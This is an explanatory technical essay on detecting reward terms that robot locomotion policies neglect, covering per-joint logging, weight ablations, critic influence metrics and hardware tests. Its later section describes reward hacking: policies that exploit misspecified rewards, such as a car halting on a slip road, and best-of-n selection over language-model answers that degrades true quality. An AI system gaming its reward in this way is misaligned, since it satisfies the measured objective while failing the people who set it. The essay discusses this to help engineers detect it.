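Training programs usually log the average weighted value of each reward term, which can hide a high torque at one joint. If each of a robot's twelve joints produces 10 N m, the sum of squared torques is 1,200. If one joint produces 34.6 N m and the others none, the sum is also 1,200, so the penalty is the same, but that joint's motor heats twelve times as fast as each motor in the first case. Logging each joint's average and peak torque in newton-metres would show the difference.

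Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, found a neglected joint that the usual statistics had missed. He trained a simulated humanoid and removed the penalty on turning its waist when it began to walk on rough ground. The waist then stayed at its 45° limit for the entire test. Every statistic in the training log looked better for this policy than for the one that later corrected the problem, including the reward (27.4 against 25.7) and the share of cases in which the robot fell (2.8% against 5.3%). A plot of the waist angle would have shown the fault immediately.

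Another of Bora's failures did not show up in the average error. The robot was supposed to lift one leg, and the training program made the movement larger whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians. The logged average was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, but the hip of the lifting leg missed its target by 1.03 radians (59°) and the foot stayed on the ground. If one of ten joints misses by that much for 30% of the movement, it adds 0.03 radians to the average. Bora recommends checking the largest error and whether the foot has left the ground.

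The random noise that helps a policy explore can distort training logs. In one case, the height of the lifted foot averaged 61–69% of its target during training, but without the noise the robot did not lift the foot at all. Noise in the ankle commands had been tipping the foot onto its toe. Measuring the policy with the noise switched off avoids this error.

The timing of test pushes can also distort the results. Bora pushed many simulated robots at the same moment after a reset, when all were at the same point in their stride. Pushes of 0.5 m/s from one side knocked over 88% of them, while pushes of 2.0 m/s knocked over only 50%. When he varied the timing, stronger pushes caused more falls, as expected. A measurement of contact force could have the same bias if it always sampled the same part of the stride. Bora's evidence comes from one simulated robot, but these errors do not depend on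 its design.

Using the same physical unit does not make two logs comparable if their simulators differ. *PhySA* (Fu, He et al., 2026) found that changing only the simulator's time step changed measured joint acceleration by a factor of almost five.

Watching a robot is a poor substitute for measuring its motion. Fu and colleagues had four commercial vision-language models rate how a simulated humanoid's gait looked. The models tended to give higher ratings to gaits with more joint acceleration, with an average correlation of 0.66. An engineer who relied on these ratings would tend to choose the jerkier gait.

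### Retraining with other weights

The most direct test is to retrain the policy with the quantity's weight in the reward set to zero. If the quantity stays at about the same level, the original policy was ignoring it.

Doubling the weight on torque and retraining helps to show why a policy ignores it. If torque falls, the original weight was probably too small. If it doesn't, the engineer can try 10 and 100 times the original weight. If torque still doesn't change, it may already be at its physical minimum, or the reward may be flat there, for example because the program clips negative totals to zero.

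Doubling the weight can also reveal a failure of training. Suppose the original policy earns 1.40 for tracking and loses 0.50 to the torque penalty. The engineer trains a second policy with twice the torque weight, but scores it with the original reward. The table shows two possible results.

| Policy | Tracking reward | Torque penalty at original weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
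| Double weight, result A | 1.36 | 0.30 | 1.06 |
| Double weight, result B | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

In result A, the second policy does better on the reward that the first was trained to maximise, so the first training run missed the optimum. Result B is to be expected if the first policy was already optimal, but it doesn't prove that.

Perfect training would never respond to a higher torque weight by using more torque. Let T₁ and Q₁ be the tracking return and total squared torque of the best policy at weight w, and T₂ and Q₂ those of the best policy at weight 2w. Because each policy is the best at its own weight,

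T₁ − wQ₁ ≥ T₂ − wQ₂

T₂ − 2wQ₂ ≥ T₁ − 2wQ₁.

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives Q₁ ≥ Q₂. If the measured torque rises when the weight doubles, the cause must be imperfect training, chance, or a difference between the measurement and the reward, such as different terrain or discounting.

Chance alone can produce large differences between training runs. Fu and colleagues developed a training method that adjusts smoothness penalties automatically. In one long training run, it produced 59.5% less joint acceleration than an earlier method. When they repeated the comparison with three new runs per method, the difference shrank to 7.2% and was not statistically significant. An engineer needs about 17 runs at each weight to have an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as the typical variation between runs.

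Removing one term at a time can also mislead when terms overlap. If either of two smoothness penalties is enough to keep the gait smooth, both appear useless until the engineer removes them together.

Testing each of fourteen reward terms at zero and at double weight, with five runs per setting and five for the original reward, takes 145 training runs, so it makes sense to start with the quantities that could damage the robot.

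### Measuring influence through the critic

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, estimate the effect of removing a reward term without retraining. They use a critic with a separate output for each term, as Munn and colleagues later did to correct conflicting gradients. Each output, Qᵢ, predicts the future return from its term after a given action, and the weighted sum of the outputs is the usual prediction of total return, Q.

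The *influence* of a term measures how much the next improvement to the policy's action would change if the term were absent:

influence of term i = λ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖.

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the action, Q₋ᵢ is the prediction without term i, and λ is the step size. Since Q is a weighted sum, the difference between the gradients of Q and Q₋ᵢ is wᵢ∇Qᵢ. Influence is therefore the term's weight multiplied by how steeply its predicted return changes with the action.

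If the robot needs a certain amount of torque in any gait, even a large penalty on that torque has little influence, because the penalty's gradient is almost zero. To compare terms, MacGlashan and colleagues divide each term's influence, which is the length of its weighted gradient, by the total. If the weighted gradients for speed, torque and posture have lengths of 3, 1 and 0.1, speed has 73% of the influence, torque 24% and posture 2%.

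MacGlashan and colleagues used the metric to diagnose a simulated two-legged walker that had to cross obstacles. Early in training, the walker often stood still. The penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the critic predicted almost no forward progress. They started the falling penalty at 1% of its normal weight and gradually raised it to 100%. Over ten runs, the walker made significantly more progress early in training. The original settings also produced a good walker eventually, so the fault only slowed training.

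In a simulated moon lander, several reward terms never had much influence. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such terms might be unnecessary or might need more attention, and the influence metric alone is not enough to tell which. An engineer who wants low torque would need to check the torque directly.

The critic's predictions must also be accurate. The lander received its landing reward only after it had sat still for many steps, during which its sensor readings did not change. The critic's inputs therefore did not show how soon the reward would arrive, and its predictions were wrong until MacGlashan and colleagues added a timer to those inputs. A critic without motor temperature among its inputs might similarly fail to predict a temperature penalty. Comparing each term's predicted return with the return the robot receives would expose such errors.

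Influence describes only small changes to the current policy. In the earlier three-gait example, efficiency might have little influence while the robot uses the fast gait, even if another gait would be more efficient. MacGlashan and colleagues also warn that the predictions do not show what would happen after training with new weights. The metric requires a critic that evaluates individual actions, as in soft actor-critic. The usual PPO critic evaluates only states, so most developers of walking robots cannot use the metric without changing their training program.

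### Measuring on the robot

All the tests described so far can miss a problem that the simulator leaves out. In *The Open Ant* (2026), researchers took policies that walked at 13 to 23 cm/s in simulation and ran them on a physical robot. All of them moved the robot in the right direction, but its legs sometimes caught in its cable and the researchers had to stop it by hand. This happened more often with some of the slower policies.

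To test for neglect on hardware, an engineer can compare a policy trained with the full reward to one trained with the quantity's weight set to zero, running both on the same robot, at the same speed and on the same floor. The starting temperature should also match, which it did not in Qian and colleagues' outdoor runs. Alternating the two policies helps separate their effects from gradual changes in the battery or the room.

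The runs must also last long enough for the motors to warm up. If a Go2 motor approaches its final temperature exponentially, then at the slow rate Ségas and colleagues reported, five minutes of walking would reveal less than a third of the eventual temperature difference between two gaits, and about 40 minutes would reveal 95%. Tests of sound and current can be much shorter, while wear may take months to appear.

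### Retesting after a change of optimiser

A reward that worked with one training algorithm may fail with a better one. Suppose an engineer wants to maximise speed minus torque, in suitable units, but sets the reward to speed minus half of torque. A new gait that adds 0.7 to speed and 1 to torque raises the reward by 0.2 but lowers the true value by 0.3. The wrong weight can appear to work with a weak algorithm that never finds this gait, but a stronger algorithm is more likely to find it.

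*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, who call a reward *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the true return. According to Bora, they showed that very few rewards meet this condition.

To study what happens as the learner becomes more capable, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty rewards and trained policies of different sizes on them. The rewards were for simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and the video game Riverraid. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. In five of the nine cases, larger networks led to lower true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden.

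In one case where behaviour changed suddenly, the reward measured the average speed of traffic instead of travel time. With small networks, the car learned to merge onto a motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. With larger networks, it learned to stop on the slip road, which kept the traffic fast but left its passengers stuck.

That reward measured the wrong quantity. Four of the nine measured the right quantities but gave one of them too little weight, which is closer to the problem of balancing a robot's reward:

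| Simulation | Quantity with too little weight | True reward with larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration | No loss |
| Traffic | Lane changes | Sudden loss |
| Epidemic | Health | No loss |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement | No loss |

A weight that is too small is therefore not always harmful. But longer training, like a larger network, can also make the learner more capable. When Pan and colleagues trained longer on Riverraid with too small a penalty on rough movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell, so an engineer who checked the policy early would have seen no problem.

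Pan and colleagues did not test robots, but in *FastTD3* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained a simulated G1 humanoid with PPO and with FastTD3, a faster algorithm that reuses past experience. With a reward that developers had tuned for PPO, PPO produced a natural walk, while FastTD3 produced abrupt arm movements that made the gait unusable on a real robot. Stronger penalties corrected this. When the team used the stronger penalties with PPO, it learned slowly and the robot walked too slowly to be useful.

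This agrees with what Booth and colleagues found on their small grid, but it doesn't prove that FastTD3 was the better optimiser. Seo and colleagues judged the gaits by their appearance and did not report how much reward each earned in this comparison. FastTD3 may have found a higher return by moving the arms abruptly, or it may have failed to learn smooth movement that would have earned more. Scoring both gaits with the same reward would help distinguish these explanations.

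*Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) compared TD3, soft actor-critic and PPO on the same objective. The first two scored better than PPO. Their simulated runners took longer strides and covered about 100 m in 10 seconds, while PPO's covered about 60 m. An engineer who had set a limit on foot impact by watching the slower runner would need to check it again for the faster ones.

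A newer algorithm doesn't necessarily optimise a given reward better. In *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), when a simulated H1 humanoid imitated 13 recorded movements, PPO earned an average return of about 1,530, compared with 1,260 for soft actor-critic and 1,080 for TD3. All three used the same settings file, which may have suited PPO better. Changing the algorithm also doesn't always require a new reward. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that one short list of reward terms worked for two humanoids with PPO and with fast versions of TD3 and soft actor-critic.

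True performance does not always keep falling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which a program picked the highest-scoring of many answers from a language model. As the number of answers grew, the true quality of the chosen answer sometimes fell or stayed flat and then rose suddenly. Whether robot training shows the same recovery is unknown.

After changing the algorithm, network size or training time, an engineer should repeat the physical measurements and compare them with the old policy's, even if the total reward has risen. Pan and colleagues tried to automate the comparison by measuring how far a new policy's actions differed from those of a trusted one. Each of their detectors did little better than chance on at least one task, partly because an unusual action can be an improvement. Comparing motor temperature, peak torque and contact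 force is more informative, because it shows directly whether the new policy has raised a quantity that the old one kept low.
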